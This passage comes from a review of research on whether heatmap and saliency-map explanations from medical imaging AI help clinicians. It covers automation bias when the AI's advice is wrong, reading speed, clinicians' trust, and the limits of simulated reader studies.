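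One biased model in this experiment relied on signs of age. According to Michigan Engineering, its heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still followed the model and diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Much of the argument over using explanations for individual patients concerns a different problem, which is maps that look plausible when the model is wrong.

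In the skin study, wrong predictions changed physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the model's errors, but these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one was no less accurate. The few who knew the answer seem to have mostly kept it, but the change in accuracy doesn't show how often the others adopted the model's mistake. The comparison with 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did, is better evidence that experience helps.

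Other experiments found that experience reduces reliance on wrong advice but doesn't always remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers saw brain scans on which software had marked harmless vessels as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Neither study used saliency maps, but the false marks, like a red patch on a heatmap, draw attention to one place.

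Even a precisely marked location may not protect physicians from wrong advice. In a randomized experiment published in 2024, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a local explanation, which was a box around the area that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. Three radiologists prepared both kinds by hand, so errors in a saliency method could not affect the result.

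When the advice was right, the physicians with boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those with example X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Only 429 readings involved wrong advice, so this second difference is very uncertain. If the readings are treated as independent, physicians with boxes could have done anywhere from about 11 points worse to 6 points better. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than the advice alone.

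In a more recent comparison, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians made more false diagnoses with heatmaps than with any other type of explanation. About half of the physicians trusted the AI's false diagnoses across all types. The evidence for the ranking is weak because each physician saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per type, and one difficult image could have put heatmaps last.

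### Speed

Reading a heatmap takes time, at least at first. Nale (2018), reporting on an early presentation of the retinal study, says that assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per image. Grading became faster with practice in all three conditions, and Ophthalmology 360 reports that grading time fell most in the condition with heatmaps. A test with only a few cases may therefore exaggerate the delay.

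Studies that found faster reading are hard to interpret. The three radiologists in the lung cancer study read about 25% faster with Grad-CAM, but they had seen the images before. *Co-Annotator* (2026) tested visual guidance for residents diagnosing macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Accuracy held steady, and speed improved little while the guidance was visible. After guidance that marked only areas of interest, residents made 4.4 correct diagnoses per minute, up from 2.9, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

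Faster reading can also mean less checking. In the experiment with 220 physicians, those shown boxes spent an average of 19.0 seconds on correct advice, compared with 22.7 seconds for those shown example X-rays. They were also quicker to agree with wrong advice. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification.

### What clinicians say about heatmaps

Clinicians often say they like heatmaps. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, twenty participants rated Grad-CAM's usefulness at 3 or more out of 5, and six rated it lower. A score of 3 is only the midpoint, so some of the twenty may have had no strong opinion. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found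 little or no effect, and one was unclear.

More trust in a model is useful only if the model is reliable. In the skin study, Grad-CAM significantly increased physicians' confidence in their diagnoses, by 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.1). The prediction alone did not significantly increase confidence, but it produced the highest average gain in accuracy. Among the 220 physicians, the type of explanation affected accuracy and speed but had no significant effect on confidence or on how useful they found the advice. Asking clinicians whether a heatmap helps is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect on their decisions.

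Distrust is just as hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined saliency maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and of colour in irrelevant places. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. The radiologists may have correctly identified a bad model, or they may have rejected a good one because its maps were unfaithful.

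Gastroenterologists interviewed for *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025) disagreed about using Grad-CAM to check whether doctors and models focus on the same area. One found this useful, but another objected that doctors and models may interpret an image differently.

### From simulated cases to practice

Researchers use simulated cases because they need to know which predictions are wrong and to have enough wrong ones to study. If a deployed model is wrong for 5% of patients, a study needs about 2,000 patients to observe 100 errors. Errors were much more common in the experiments, where the suggestions were wrong for 2 of 12 photographs in the lay study, 2 of 8 chest X-rays and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. An experiment with a dozen cases can't show whether a doctor who meets an error only once a week would stop checking,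 or would learn over several months which mistakes the model tends to make.

The test conditions also differ from clinical practice. Half of the moles in the skin study were melanomas, far more than a doctor or a worried patient would normally see. The physicians were not given medical histories and could not examine the patients, which Xu and colleagues name as a limitation. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians much more information, but in a survey where a wrong answer harmed nobody. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiographers and students, participants used their own devices and could not return to an earlier image until the end of the examination. Their accuracy was lower than expected, which the researchers partly attribute to these conditions.

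It is unclear whether simulations make heatmaps look better or worse than they are. Without other information about the patient, readers may depend more on the model. But people who know they are in an experiment about AI may look for its mistakes more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift.

The timing of the model's suggestion can also affect how much people rely on it. Xu and colleagues had some participants give a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion and showed it to others from the start. Final accuracy was about the same, but showing the suggestion first usually increased the share of participants who were right only when the model was right. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. Studies in which doctors make their own diagnosis first may therefore understate how much doctors rely on software that displays its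 heatmap as soon as the image opens.

### What a null result leaves open

A finding of no benefit from one kind of map may not apply to others. The neurosurgeons saw fine-grained SmoothGrad maps, while the participants in the skin study saw Grad-CAM's broad patches. How a map is displayed can also matter. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a test in which 16 spine surgeons, radiologists and other medical professionals compared colour schemes for class activation maps and were more accurate and more confident with the traditional colours.

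Explanations with more content than a heatmap may do better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) compared a system that gives detailed explanations in dermatologists' terms with a standard system that gives none. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and accuracy improved, according to the title. In another experiment, 118 people saw LIME maps, layer-wise relevance propagation maps or counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to alter the model's prediction. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, participants understood the counterfactual images better and trusted them more, but these participants were not medical experts.

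A null result can also occur because the map contains no sign that the prediction is wrong, or because readers miss or ignore a sign that is there, as with the biased model that highlighted bones. Training or a better display might help in the second case, but training will not help in the first. Reader studies alone can't always distinguish the two, but researchers can first test whether anything measurable in the maps predicts the model's errors.

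Such a test should use the model's confidence as the baseline, because a confidence score is easier to display than a heatmap. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* reports finding no earlier test of whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does when a model moves to another hospital.
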